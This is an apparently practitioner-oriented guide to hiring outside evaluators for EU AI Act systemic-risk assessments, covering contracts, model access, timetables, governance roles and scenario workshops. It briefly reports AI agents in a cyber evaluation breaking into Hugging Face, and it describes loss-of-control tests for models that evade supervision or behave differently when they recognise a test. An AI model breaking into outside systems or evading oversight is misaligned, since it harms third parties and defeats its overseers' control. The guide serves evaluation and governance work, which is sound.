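The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives developers a starting point for judging expertise. An evaluation team should combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. Any one of the following is an indication that someone is qualified:

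- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk
- experience of designing an evaluation method for that risk that is widely used, or published and peer-reviewed
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

The team as a whole needs both technical skill and knowledge of biology. The invented company's engineers could provide much of the technical skill, and a virologist could provide the biology. But a virologist with an excellent publication record may never have tested a language model. The company should ask to see a previous evaluation, with confidential parts removed, and ask how the adviser ruled out poor elicitation as the cause of the model's failures. Someone who has done this work can describe what they tried and what they would have tried with more time.

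An adviser's expertise also has to match the risk. Signatories must consider four risks for every model the chapter covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The AI Office split its search for technical help into several lots, and the FAR.AI consortium needed six organisations to cover the first of these risks alone. If one small consultancy claims to cover all four, the invented company should ask who would do each part. It might do better to hire one adviser for biology and another for cyber, and to ask the first one it hires what expertise is still missing.

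Advisers should explain how they protect a client's model and test results, and be open about past security problems. Such problems do not necessarily rule an adviser out, and a developer can learn more from how an organisation responded to one than from a general assurance that it takes security seriously. METR, for example, disclosed two incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole an access key for public models and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes the attackers did not reach sensitive information.

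The company should ask the adviser for a written declaration of interests. A competitor may own part of the adviser, as Meta owns part of Scale. An adviser may also publish ratings of companies' safety frameworks, as SaferAI has done, and could then rate one it helped write. An adviser's funding may also create a conflict. SaferAI told Manifund that it could not publish a full list of its funders but might disclose more in private, so a prospective client should ask for those details.

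Advisers who also work for the regulator are harder to avoid, because METR, SaferAI, FAR.AI and SecureBio all have contracts to help the AI Office. Their experience could help a company write its first report for that office. But the FAR.AI consortium will also assess leading models for the AI Office, so the invented company should find out whether its adviser's colleagues might later assess its own model. Its contract with the adviser can require that different people do the advising and the assessing, and forbid them to share confidential information.

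### Agreeing the terms

The contract should specify which model version, risks and questions the adviser will cover, and what they will deliver. A request to "check whether our model is safe" is too vague. The invented company could instead ask a biosecurity adviser to write three scenarios in which a novice misuses the model, choose tests for the hardest steps, supervise the engineers running them and explain how much can be concluded from the results. The company should pay in instalments that don't depend on the results or on whether it releases the model.

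The adviser will probably need more access than an ordinary customer has. Under the Code, suitable access can include the model's internal activations, the raw scores behind its outputs and its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). Suitable access also includes the version with the fewest safeguards, so that testers can tell a refusal from a lack of ability. Developers often give CAISI versions like this.

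The invented company may not yet have a version of its model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Its engineers could use a copy saved before they trained the model to refuse, if they kept one, or they could train the refusals away. Both options take planning. The company especially needs this version if it plans to publish the model's weights.

This access creates a security problem. At two bytes per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The adviser should normally work on the company's machines, using individual accounts that require two-factor authentication and that the company closes afterwards. The contract also needs rules for dangerous outputs such as working attack code, including where the adviser stores them and who can read them. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* describes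 CAISI's research with OpenMined, a non-profit, on privacy-preserving evaluation methods, but companies still need these precautions today.

The invented company should also give its advisers the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's request), relevant details of the training data and the results of earlier tests. Without this information, an adviser might spend a week discovering something the engineers already know, or use test questions that were in the training data.

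Computing time is easy to overlook when agreeing a budget. The adviser needs enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, as well as an engineer who can fix faults. If the invented company set aside 16 chips for four weeks at 2 euros per chip-hour, it would pay about 21,500 euros, just over a thousandth of what it spent on training. Saving part of that sum would not justify giving the model only one attempt at each task.

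Confidentiality terms should protect the company's secrets but still let it meet its duties. A signatory's model report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the company must keep descriptions of its evaluations for at least ten years after release. If the adviser owns the test questions and forbids the company to share them, the company can't provide those samples. The contract should allow disclosure to the AI Office through a secure channel and require the adviser to hand over the records before deleting its copies.

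The parties should also agree who may publish what. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is a useful example. METR gave each company a private report and let it decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but the companies had no editorial control. An adviser usually needs less freedom than METR had, because its findings are part of the developer's own assessment, but it should at least be able to correct a false public account of its work. If the invented company announces that biosecurity experts approved its model when they only helped to choose the tests, the adviser must be free to correct that claim.

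When the adviser has a right to publish, the contract should limit how long the company can delay publication. Under the Code, when independent evaluators study a model after its release, the developer can normally hold back their findings for no more than 30 business days. The same limit would be reasonable in the adviser's contract, with a longer delay for details that would make an attack easier.

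Advisers will usually want to limit their liability, often to the size of their fee. If the invented company paid an adviser 80,000 euros, a limit of that size would cover less than half a percent of the 17.5 million it spent on training. The company can ask for a higher limit for leaks of its model or data, since those are within the adviser's control. It should also confirm in writing that the adviser may attack the model's safeguards, so that nobody later treats authorised testing as a breach of the terms of use.

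Finally, the contract should cover what happens if the adviser finds something alarming. The adviser could telephone a named executive and a named board member the same day, save the evidence, share the details only with people who need them, and pause any test that could affect outside systems. Tests can themselves cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR lists its investigation of the incident on its *Featured Research* page. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, so it needs to hear from the adviser immediately.

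The executives might hear the warning and decide to release the model anyway. The contract should let the adviser take the matter to the board, and should not stop them from informing a regulator. Under the Code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company does not retaliate against people who worked for it and report systemic risks to the authorities on reasonable grounds. This seems broad enough to include advisers.

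### A timetable for the invented company

The most useful figure for planning is 20 business days, which the Code gives as an example of the minimum time suitable for most evaluations. This covers adapting the tests, fixing faults in them, running them and analysing the results, but not finding an adviser or responding to the adviser's findings. The timetable below works back from the release date, assuming that the company notifies the Commission at the start of the eighteenth week before release.

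| Week before release | Work |
|---|---|
| 18 | Notify the Commission and send possible advisers a short description of the work |
| 17 to 15 | Hire an adviser for the framework, set the limits and confirm it by the end of week 15 |
| 14 to 13 | Check conflicts, sign the testing contracts, open accounts and prepare the version with fewest safeguards |
| 12 to 11 | Write threat scenarios and choose tests |
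| 10 to 7 | Adapt, run and analyse the tests (20 business days) |
| 6 to 5 | Investigate surprising results and repeat doubtful runs |
| 4 to 3 | Strengthen safeguards and test again |
| 2 | Complete the model report |
| 1 | Management decides whether to release |
| Release | The AI Office has the report |

Apart from the 20 days and the legal deadlines, these periods are estimates. A company with a good reference model might need less time, and one that has to build new tests will need more. Public holidays and slow contract negotiations could easily add two weeks.

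The framework is due four weeks after notification, and the company probably can't choose and contract all its advisers by then. It therefore makes sense to begin with a small contract for the framework and arrange the testing separately.

The advisers for the different risks can all work at the same time, in weeks 10 to 7, if the company has enough machines and engineers. If the same two engineers have to support every test, the work may take twice as long. The company should start looking for an independent evaluator in week 18, since the evaluator will also need time with the model.

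Weeks 6 to 3 give the company time to act on the results. If the cyber tests find that users can easily get around the safeguards, the engineers need time to improve them and the adviser needs time to attack them again. These are the weeks managers are most likely to cut, because they can look like spare time.

### Calling advisers two weeks before launch

Suppose instead that the invented company calls a biosecurity adviser ten business days before release. Even if everyone hurries, the contract, conflict checks and accounts take three days. That leaves seven days for testing, about a third of the time the Code suggests, and the company still has to write its report.

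The engineers have not prepared a version without refusal training, so the model refuses many of the biology questions and gets a low score. The adviser can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is only refusing to answer. On the eighth day, an engineer gives the model better tools and several attempts, and it completes a task it had failed earlier. The earlier results look too low, but there is no time to repeat them. If managers put the original score in the report, they will be relying on a result the adviser no longer trusts.

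The framework would probably be late too, because the company would have to confirm it on the day the adviser arrived. The engineers would probably have run some tests by then, so it would be tempting to set the limits just above the scores.

The extra 15 business days that the AI Office may allow for a model report don't solve this problem, because the interim report must already include a detailed justification for accepting the risks. The company can use the extension to finish the document but not the assessment. It also can't avoid the deadline by launching to a few customers first, since the first commercial supply of the model in the EU counts as placing it on the market, even if the customers pay nothing.

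Large developers can also be late with their documents. Campos complains that Google released Gemini 2.5 well before the document describing its safety tests, which left outsiders unsure whether Google had tested the model before releasing it. But while the invented company has only the adviser it has just called, a large developer at least has its own specialists, who may have been testing the model for months.

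The adviser can still use the two weeks to review the existing tests, list the most important gaps and state in writing that there was not enough time for a proper assessment. The company should then postpone the release, especially if it plans to publish the weights.

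## Dividing the work and keeping the decision with the developer

An adviser who thinks a model needs more testing can recommend a delay, but only the developer can order one. Advisers contribute specialist knowledge and a good deal of labour, while the developer contributes knowledge of its own model and makes the choices that could put other people at risk. Some of those choices come up in work that looks purely technical.

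| Task | What an adviser may do | What the developer must do | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing hazards | Suggest risks the staff have missed | Describe the model and its planned uses, and adopt the final list | The adviser knows the threats, but staff know the product |
| Modelling threats | Write out step by step how someone could cause harm | Check the steps against the model's actual tools, users and release plans | A scenario for a hosted model may not fit published weights |
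| Designing tests | Choose tasks and explain what success or failure would mean | Agree beforehand which results would change the decision | Managers can otherwise dismiss an unwelcome result |
| Running tests | Run specialist tests or supervise the engineers | Provide access, machines and staff, and keep the records | Staff will have to repeat the tests on later versions |
| Drafting | Draft technical passages and criticise the rest | Write the reasons for the decision and check every claim | Only the managers know why they decided as they did |
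| Setting risk limits | Explain what each possible limit would allow | Choose the limits and justify them | The choice is about acceptable harm as well as science |
| Accepting the remaining risk | Give a written opinion on the evidence | Decide, and sign the decision | The developer controls the model and profits from it |
| Releasing | Recommend conditions, such as withholding the weights | Decide whether, when and how to release | Only the developer can stop or restrict the release |
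| Monitoring | Suggest warning signs and review samples | Watch how people use the model, and act on problems | The developer has the logs and can change the model |
| Reporting incidents | Help find the cause | Report to the authorities on time | The legal duty falls on the developer |

A developer can easily hand over too much of the decision when it sets risk limits. The invented company's managers don't know what score on a biology test should worry them, so they may adopt whatever number the adviser suggests. They can keep the decision by asking the adviser for two or three possible limits, each with a description of what someone could do with a model that scores just below it. For example, a model just below the lower limit might sometimes help a biology graduate fix a failed experiment, while one just below the higher limit might guide an untrained person through most of a procedure.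 The managers can compare these descriptions without knowing virology.

Test design also involves such judgements. An adviser who recruits biology students as "novices" may get very different results from one who recruits office workers. The company should ask about these choices before testing begins.

Unlike an adviser, the developer can withdraw the model or repair its safeguards if its choice of limits turns out to be wrong. That is a good reason to make the developer responsible for the choice. But it earns money from a release while strangers bear much of the risk, and a disinterested expert might well choose better limits, so outsiders should still check its judgement.

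Incident reporting is a more practical reason to keep responsibility inside the company. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a signatory has two days to file an initial report after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days if someone died. It then updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submits a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An adviser whose contract ended at release can't do this. Signatories recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so managers shouldn't wait for an adviser to establish fault before reporting.

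### What the law requires of the provider

The AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a model. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces Article 55 as amended in July 2026. The article assigns the systemic-risk duties described earlier to the provider and does not mention advisers.

The definition of a provider includes a company that has someone else develop a model for it and then places the model on the market. The invented company would therefore be the provider even if it had paid another firm to do all the training, so it remains the provider when it pays only for help with the risk assessment.

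The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*. For the invented company, 3% of turnover is only 600,000 euros, so the maximum is 15 million, or three quarters of its annual turnover. A company with a turnover of 2 billion euros could be fined up to 60 million, but that is only 3% of its turnover. The Commission doesn't have to impose the maximum, but a small developer has a lot to lose if it relies on poor advice.

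The Commission can also evaluate a model itself. An EU implementing regulation, published on EUR-Lex, sets out how it involves independent experts. The invented company might therefore have to defend its assessment to experts it did not choose, long after its own adviser has left.

Signatories of the Code promise to go ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Under Measure 8.1, they also divide responsibility for those risks among their supervisory board, executives, operational teams and any internal or external assurance providers. The only outsiders on this list are the external assurance providers, such as auditors. A company that doesn't sign the Code has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its legal duties.

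### Four roles among 60 staff

Measure 8.1 describes four responsibilities and an arrangement a signatory can adopt to satisfy the measure. The reliefs for SMEs and SMCs reduce the number of people and committees needed.

| Responsibility | Usual arrangement | Relief for SMEs and SMCs | The invented company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight: supervising how the company manages risk | A board committee or independent body | One board member can take primary responsibility | A non-executive director |
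| Ownership: managing the risks and responding to incidents | Executives who run research or products | None | Head of research |
| Support and monitoring: helping with the work and checking that it happens | An executive who does not run research or products | At least one executive | Chief operating officer |
| Assurance: telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | An audit head or similar, with internal audit and outside help as appropriate | The board reviews the arrangements periodically | The chair, who leads a yearly board review |

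The relief for support and monitoring doesn't repeat the rule that this executive must not also run research or products. The head of research would be monitoring her own work if she held both roles, though the invented company might think the relief permits this. The chief operating officer is a better choice, but he too may want the income from an early launch, so his bonus should not depend on the release date. The Code recommends incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and signatories also have to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing. The chief operating officer could need a day a week for the role in normal times and much more before a release.

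Some companies of this size have no non-executive directors. If the founders fill every seat on the invented company's board, it could appoint an outside director or set up a small independent council, which the Code also allows.

The adviser holds none of the four roles. She works with the engineers every day, but she should send her findings to the head of research and the chief operating officer at the same time and be able to contact the non-executive director directly. Otherwise the person most committed to the model could decide which findings the others see.

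### What a contract can shift

A contract can transfer work and some of its cost. The adviser might agree to repeat a faulty test for free, or to pay compensation if it leaks the company's model. It may also owe damages for careless work, usually up to an agreed limit.

The company remains the provider whatever the contract says. It still has to meet the deadlines, cooperate with the Commission and answer for the release. The Commission would impose any fine on the company. The company would need to ask a lawyer whether it could recover the money from the adviser, but it would rarely recover much. Under the 80,000-euro liability limit in the earlier example, the adviser would cover about half a percent of the maximum fine.

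A contract between a developer and an adviser cannot take away the rights of people outside it. Someone harmed by an attack that used the model did not agree to the adviser's limit on liability. Managers should therefore treat an adviser's liability as an incentive for careful work, not as insurance for the release.

### Responsible in name only

This gives a clear legal answer, but a serious objection is that it can leave nobody who understands the evidence responsible for the outcome. Suppose the biosecurity adviser gives the invented company a 40-page report concluding that the model is safe to release. The managers can't follow the biology, so they sign because the adviser approved. In practice, the adviser has made the decision. The managers are legally responsible for a judgement they could not have made themselves, and the adviser can say that she only gave advice.

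People do take responsibility for decisions based on expertise they lack. A patient consents to surgery she couldn't perform, for example, but she is mostly accepting a risk to herself, while the company is accepting one on behalf of people who have no say. The threat of a fine gives managers a reason to look for a good adviser, but it doesn't help them judge whether an adviser is good.

The British nuclear industry depends heavily on contractors, and its operators must be "intelligent customers". According to *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), guidance from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), this means that an operator can recognise when it needs outside work, specify and supervise that work, set suitable standards for it, and evaluate the result before accepting it. The operator cannot delegate its overall responsibility for safety, and ONR regards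 its board as the ultimate intelligent customer.

ONR says that if contractors prepare a safety case, the operator must know enough to check their method, data and assumptions, understand the limitations and challenge the work. The operator does not necessarily need to know enough to carry out the detailed analysis itself, but it should be able to lead in presenting the argument to the regulator.

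This answers much of the objection well. The invented company's engineers aren't biologists, but they can ask how many attempts the model had, whether it still refused some questions, how much the score rose with extra effort, and whether the test questions were in the training data. They can also read a sample of the answers and ask the adviser which step of an attack each test represents and what result would have changed her mind.

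But they can't tell whether she chose the right step. If she tests the model on growing a virus when the hardest part is obtaining it, the engineers could check every calculation and still miss the mistake. To check this judgement, the company needs a second biosecurity specialist, perhaps for only a day or two. ONR similarly allows operators to bring in experts to help confirm that a contractor's work is complete. Two specialists may overlook the same thing, but if they disagree, the managers know that the question is open.

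### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Nuclear operators have some advantages that a small AI developer lacks. They can compare a contractor's work with established engineering standards, whereas methods of testing AI models change quickly and specialists often disagree about them. Nuclear operators also need a licence, which requires them to have adequate staff and money, and ONR's inspectors look for evidence that they can explain why they chose a contractor and how they judged the work. An AI developer can place a model on the EU market without passing a comparable inspection of its staff.

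ONR expects an operator to identify posts where it depends on one person and to plan for losing that person. In a company of only 60 people, almost every specialist post is like that. ONR prefers directly employed staff for the core of this work, but it also accepts "embedded" contractors, who go through the operator's own training and competence checks and work under its arrangements. The invented company could embed a risk specialist for a year in the same way, but that specialist should not be the one who accepts work from their own firm.

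ONR's guidance gives stronger evidence of the problem than of the solution. It lists events to which decisions about using and managing contractors directly contributed, including the Buncefield oil depot fire in 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, but it doesn't measure how much safer operators become when they are intelligent customers. Still, the main idea isn't specific to reactors. A company that can't question a contractor's work will miss mistakes that a better-informed one would catch, and impressive documents can make this harder to notice, as they did with Britain's Nimrod aircraft.

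The principle also applies to companies that adapt someone else's model. ONR considers an outside firm that designs a nuclear plant an important resource, but not part of the operator's own safety capability. The operator has to act as an intelligent customer for the design. A company that adapts an open-weight model likewise needs someone who can question the original developer's account of what it tested.

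### The external data protection officer

EU privacy law already allows an outside expert to advise a company without taking over its liability. Hospitals, for example, must appoint a data protection officer, as must companies whose core business involves monitoring people on a large scale. The officer can be an employee or an outside person or firm on a service contract. According to the *Guidelines on Data Protection Officers (‘DPOs’)* (2016, revised 2017) from the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, an EU advisory body, the officer is not personally responsible if the company breaks data protection rules.

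The law protects the officer's independence in return. A company can't tell its officer what conclusion to reach, or dismiss or penalise the officer for giving unwelcome advice. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management, and should be able to give a dissenting opinion to the decision-makers. The Working Party also recommends that a company record its reasons when it doesn't follow the advice. According to Arent Fox's *A29WP Issues Guidance Addressing GDPR Woes*, a law firm's summary, those reasons belong in the written assessment of the project's privacy effects.

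An AI safety adviser holds no equivalent legal office, so the company has to write these protections into the contract. It should also avoid giving the adviser a title that implies more authority than she has. The Working Party warns companies not to call a privacy consultant a data protection officer unless they have been appointed as one. If the invented company called its part-time adviser "chief safety officer", customers might assume that she could stop a release.

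The data protection officer's role shows that advice and liability can be kept apart, but it is a weaker answer to the objection about understanding. A manager with no legal training can usually follow an explanation of why the company shouldn't keep customers' medical records, but would find it much harder to check an explanation of why a model's failure on a virology test is reassuring. The invented company therefore needs to give its adviser the officer's protections and to have staff with the intelligent customer's knowledge.

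### The least a developer needs in-house

Neither the Code nor ONR gives a minimum number of staff. For the invented company, responsibility in more than name would seem to require at least the following:

- The head of research can explain the whole argument for release, including its weakest point, without the adviser's help.
- One engineer can rerun the tests, read the model's answers and recognise a failure caused by the set-up. A colleague knows enough to take over.
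- The chief operating officer can tell which conclusions come from measurements and which from the adviser's judgement, and knows when to pay for a second opinion.
- The non-executive director understands the limits well enough to question a result that falls just inside them, and has the authority to stop a release.

Only the engineer would need to work on safety full-time. The others need training and protected time, and the adviser can provide much of the training while she does the assessment.

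The company can test itself with a rehearsal about two weeks before the decision. The head of research presents the argument for release to the non-executive director and answers his questions for an hour. The adviser listens without helping, then lists the mistakes. Small errors don't matter much. But if the head of research can't explain why the biology tests support the conclusion, the company isn't ready to release the model, however good the adviser's report is. It can postpone the release while the head of research learns, or embed a specialist who can do this part of the job.

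### Giving an outsider a binding vote

A developer can also promise not to proceed without outside agreement. METR includes such a promise in its template for developers behind the frontier. Once a model exceeds one of the early thresholds, the developer writes a report on the dangerous abilities the model probably lacks. A company committee and an outside organisation review the report, can ask for more information, and make the final decision on which abilities they can rule out. If they can't rule one out, the developer must put the required protections in place or halt development and deployment until it can. The outside organisation must also approve a safety case before the developer trains its leading model further.

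The outsider therefore votes on the model's abilities, while the developer decides how much harm is acceptable by writing limits and their consequences into its policy beforehand. But those consequences follow automatically, so an outsider who finds the evidence inadequate can in effect block a release.

For a small company, the main benefit of a binding vote is protection from its own deadlines. Managers can ignore advice in the last week before a launch, but ignoring a binding vote would break a public commitment. Unlike ordinary advice, the vote also requires someone who understands the evidence to agree before the company can rely on it.

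The template leaves two gaps that the invented company should fill. It has no rule for disagreements between the committee and the outsider, so the company should require both to agree before ruling out an ability. The committee can also change the policy without the outsider's agreement, so a determined management could remove the outsider's vote in two weeks. The company could promise six months' notice of any change to the voting rule and no changes while an assessment is under way.

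Giving an outsider a binding vote also has drawbacks. An outsider who wants to keep the client may approve too easily, while one who loses nothing from a delay may be too cautious. Staff may also check less carefully because they expect the outsider to catch their mistakes. The adviser who helped write the report should not have the vote, since she would be approving her own work.

The company remains responsible for the release after bringing in an outsider. It is still the provider under the AI Act, and it chose the outsider, supplied the information and released the model. The outsider is answerable for the honesty and competence of its own finding, and the contract may make it liable for serious errors, but neither reduces the company's responsibility. The policy should therefore require both the outsider's agreement and the managers' own decision before a release, so that managers can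 still reject one the outsider has approved. A signatory of the Code also has to describe in its framework whether and how outside input affects its decisions to proceed.

### The decision record

Whether an adviser has a vote or only an opinion, the company should record what it did with each important piece of advice. Signatories have to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment so they can show them to the AI Office on request. The model report must also describe how the company decided to proceed, whether outside input informed the decision, and what foreseeable conditions would undermine the justification. This is much easier to write from notes made at the time.

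A page is enough for most decisions, and should contain:

- the model version and the question the company put to the adviser
- the advice in the adviser's own words, with her confidence in it and any limits on her evidence
- what the company accepted and refused, with reasons for both
- any action that follows, who will do it and by when
- any disagreement that remains
- the events that would make the company reconsider
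- the names of those who decided, with signatures and dates

At the invented company, the head of research and the chief operating officer sign each record, and the non-executive director also signs records about limits or release. The adviser signs only to confirm that the record states her advice accurately. Her signature shouldn't appear under the decision, because readers could take it for approval.

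Reasons for accepting advice are as important as reasons for refusing it. If the only reason managers can give is that the adviser recommended it, they probably haven't understood it. A regulator might use a record of rejected advice against managers, but the same record could show that they had a sensible reason, which would be hard to prove from memory two years later.

### A disagreement about publishing the weights

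The invented company plans to publish its model's weights in five weeks. One of its tests has 200 questions about why laboratory procedures fail, and the company has set a limit of 60 correct answers (30%). The version with the fewest safeguards gets 48 right at first. After the engineers give it better tools and more attempts, it gets 56, or 28%.

The head of research concludes that the model is below the limit and wants to go ahead. The biosecurity adviser recommends treating the limit as reached and keeping the weights private. She points out that the score was still rising when testing stopped, and that anyone who downloads the weights can keep raising it.

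The engineer can check part of this without knowing any biology. If the 200 questions are a fair sample of the problems that matter, the standard error of the score is:

√(0.28 × 0.72 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.032

The 95% range is about twice that on either side, or roughly 22% to 34%, so the true figure could easily be above the limit. The Code also requires a safety margin for poor elicitation and for improvements after the assessment, and a gap of four questions is a very small one.

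The head of research reasonably replies that the company chose a cautious limit, and that changing the plan whenever a score comes close would make the limit meaningless. The chief operating officer can't settle the biology, but he notices that the two of them disagree about something the company can test: whether more effort would take the score past 60. He proposes that the engineers spend two more weeks training the model on harmless laboratory protocols. With 16 chips at 2 euros an hour each, the computing costs about 10,750 euros. The non-executive director agrees to postpone the release by two weeks, and all three sign a record that includes the head of research's objection.

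After the extra training, the model gets 67 questions right. The head of research now accepts that the model has reached the limit. The company follows its framework by keeping the weights private, strengthening the safeguards on a hosted version and assessing the risks again. The adviser attacks the new safeguards and finds no reliable way around them. The company releases the hosted version two weeks later than planned, and notes in the record that it will reconsider if users start getting past the safeguards.

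If the score had stayed at 56, the managers and the adviser might have continued to disagree. The managers could then reasonably have recorded their reasons and released a hosted version over the adviser's objection, because they could withdraw it later. Publishing the weights would have been harder to defend, since the company could not take them back if the adviser turned out to be right.

The adviser would have had good reason to withdraw if the managers had seen the score of 67 and then raised the limit to 80 and published the weights. Before withdrawing, she should object in writing to the chief operating officer and the non-executive director, and ask to speak to the board. If the board supports the change, she can resign, hand over her records and insist that the company not use her name to support the release. The Code has no rule about advisers withdrawing, so the contract needs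 one.

Her resignation would not stop the release or relieve the company of any duty. The company would have to record how and why it changed the limit, give the AI Office the revised framework within five business days, and explain its decision in the model report. It should also show her letter to any adviser it hires in her place. She shouldn't resign over every rejected recommendation, because she can still help improve the safeguards if she stays. The case for leaving is much stronger when the company hides evidence, misrepresents her advice or changes a limit to fit a result.

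## Carrying out the risk assessment with outside specialists

A full assessment under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has four steps. The developer identifies the risks its model could create, analyses each one, and compares the results with its limits. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the steps. Signatories do this at least once before release, though the lighter routes described earlier shorten the process. Between full assessments they run quicker tests, often automated, at points they have set in advance, such as after a certain amount of training.

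The developer's engineers and an outside specialist know different things at every step.

| Step | What the engineers know | What the specialist knows | How they combine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | The training data, planned tools and likely users | How people have caused such harm before, and why others failed | A scenario workshop |
| Analyse them | How to run the model and spot technical faults | Which abilities matter and what a good answer looks like | The specialist chooses tasks, the engineers run them, and both read the answers |
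| Compare with limits | How uncertain the scores are | What someone could do with a model at that level | A joint written finding for the managers |
| Mitigate and reassess | Which safeguards they can build | How a determined person would try to get around them | The specialist attacks, the engineers repair, and the specialist attacks again |

### Identifying the risks

Signatories begin with five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They list the harms of each type that their model might cause, then decide which are systemic, partly by asking whether each harm could significantly affect the EU market and spread widely. Finally, they add any of the four risks named in the Code that are missing from the list.

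An adviser can do much of the background research before she meets the engineers. She can go through incident databases, interview colleagues and find out what other available models can do. The adviser and the engineers need to review the training data together, because the engineers can search 30 trillion tokens but may not know which kinds of document to look for.

The engineers also know about sources of risk that have little to do with the model's intelligence, such as the tools it can use, the number of users, how easily someone could remove its safeguards, and whether the company will publish the weights. An adviser who sees only benchmark scores will miss these.

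### A scenario workshop

For each risk, signatories write scenarios describing how the harm might come about. The Code leaves the method to them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists scenario analysis and consultation with internal and external experts among the ways to identify risks, and a workshop combines the two. The invented company could spend half a day on each risk, with two engineers, the head of research, a product manager and the adviser, and the chief operating officer in the chair. It might go like this:

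1. A week beforehand, the engineers send the adviser a short description of the model, its tools, its expected users and the release plan.
2. Everyone writes down scenarios alone before the discussion, because people who hear the expert first tend to repeat her ideas.
3. The group describes each scenario in the same terms: who causes the harm, what skills and money they have, what they must do, and what stops them today.
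4. The adviser points out the stages at which most people fail. The engineers say whether the model might help with those stages.
5. Participants estimate the chance of success at each stage separately, then discuss any large differences.
6. The group writes a question for testing about each important stage, and agrees which answers would change the decision.

The chair should keep any detail that could help an attacker in a restricted record, and give other staff a more general version.

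Suppose the invented company discusses the novice who wants to break into a hospital's network. The adviser has assumed that the novice would copy instructions from a chat window and make mistakes. An engineer mentions that the next version will run code itself, so the novice may not have to copy anything. Neither had seen this problem alone, because the adviser didn't know about the feature and the engineer didn't know that novices usually went wrong when copying instructions.

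The estimates help the company decide what to test. Suppose the group divides the attack into four stages and thinks that a novice with existing tools has a 50% chance of completing the first, 10% for the second, 40% for the third and 50% for the fourth. If each figure assumes success at the stage before, the chance of completing the whole attack is:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%

If the model raised the first stage from 50% to 90%, the total would reach only 1.8%. Raising the second from 10% to 40% would bring it to 4%, so the company should test the second stage most thoroughly. Without the adviser, the engineers might well have focused on the first, especially if they had already noticed that the model was good at it.

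These percentages are guesses, so the adviser should give ranges and explain the basis for them. Signatories can also describe probability and severity in words. If nobody has good evidence for a number, "unlikely, but very severe", with reasons, is more honest than "1.8%".

### The four named risks

The same workshop format works for all four risks, but the tests and the specialists differ.

| Risk | What it covers | Cheap first tests | More demanding tests | Suitable specialist |
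|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making attacks or accidents easier or more harmful | Questions on relevant science and laboratory practice | Expert marking of long answers; studies with people doing harmless substitute tasks | A different one for each kind of weapon |
| Loss of control | People becoming unable to direct, change or shut down a model reliably | Long tasks that the model does alone | Simulated workplaces where the model could evade supervision | A researcher who studies autonomous AI |
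| Cyber offence | Large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Short security exercises | Simulated networks | A professional who tests companies' defences |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or important decision-makers | Scripted conversations marked against a checklist | Experiments with volunteers | A social scientist who runs experiments |

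When assessing biological risk, a language-model developer also needs to consider other software its model could operate. RAND, an American research organisation, tested how well seven leading language-model agents chose suitable biological tools for a task, and studied how agents worked with two such tools. It argues that assessments should cover agents and tools together, but notes that such assessments are limited. The invented company's adviser should therefore ask which outside tools a customer could connect to the model, even if the company doesn't supply any.

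The engineers probably understand loss of control better than any other risk, because they have watched their model misbehave in training. But they may still confuse tests of ability, which show whether the model can get around its supervision when told to try, with tests of tendency, which show whether it does so unprompted. The specialist can design tests that distinguish the two, and can look for signs that the model behaved differently because it recognised a test. All this work needs a sealed environment, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

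Cyber offence has some of the most developed tests, including AISI's short tasks and simulated network. A small developer can start with public exercises and bring in a specialist mainly to judge how far success in a simulation would carry over to an actively defended network.

Manipulation is harder to measure because a small effect on each person can matter if the model reaches enough people. If the invented company had 200,000 users and its model changed the minds of one in a hundred, that would be 2,000 people. An experiment with 100 volunteers could easily miss an effect that small. The Code also stresses long conversations and influence that people don't notice, but volunteers have usually agreed to join an AI study and may be on their guard.

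### Choosing tests, from question sets to human studies

It makes sense for a company to start with cheap tests and pay for harder ones only where the results leave doubt. A question set takes engineers a day or two to run. If the model does very badly on knowledge that any attacker would need, despite a serious effort by the testers to draw that knowledge out, the company may be able to stop there. A high score means the company should test further, though it doesn't show that the model could cause harm, since knowing about a procedure is different from carrying it out.

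The next tests are practical tasks that the model has to complete from start to finish. They are closer to real misuse and more expensive to build. The specialist chooses tasks that match the difficult stages from the workshop, and replaces anything dangerous with a harmless task that needs the same skill.

Expert red-teaming is less scripted. Specialists use the model as an attacker might, follow up whatever looks promising, and often find problems nobody thought to write a test for. Signatories have to include some open-ended testing of this kind. If the experts find nothing, they may only have run out of time or ideas, so they should record what they tried.

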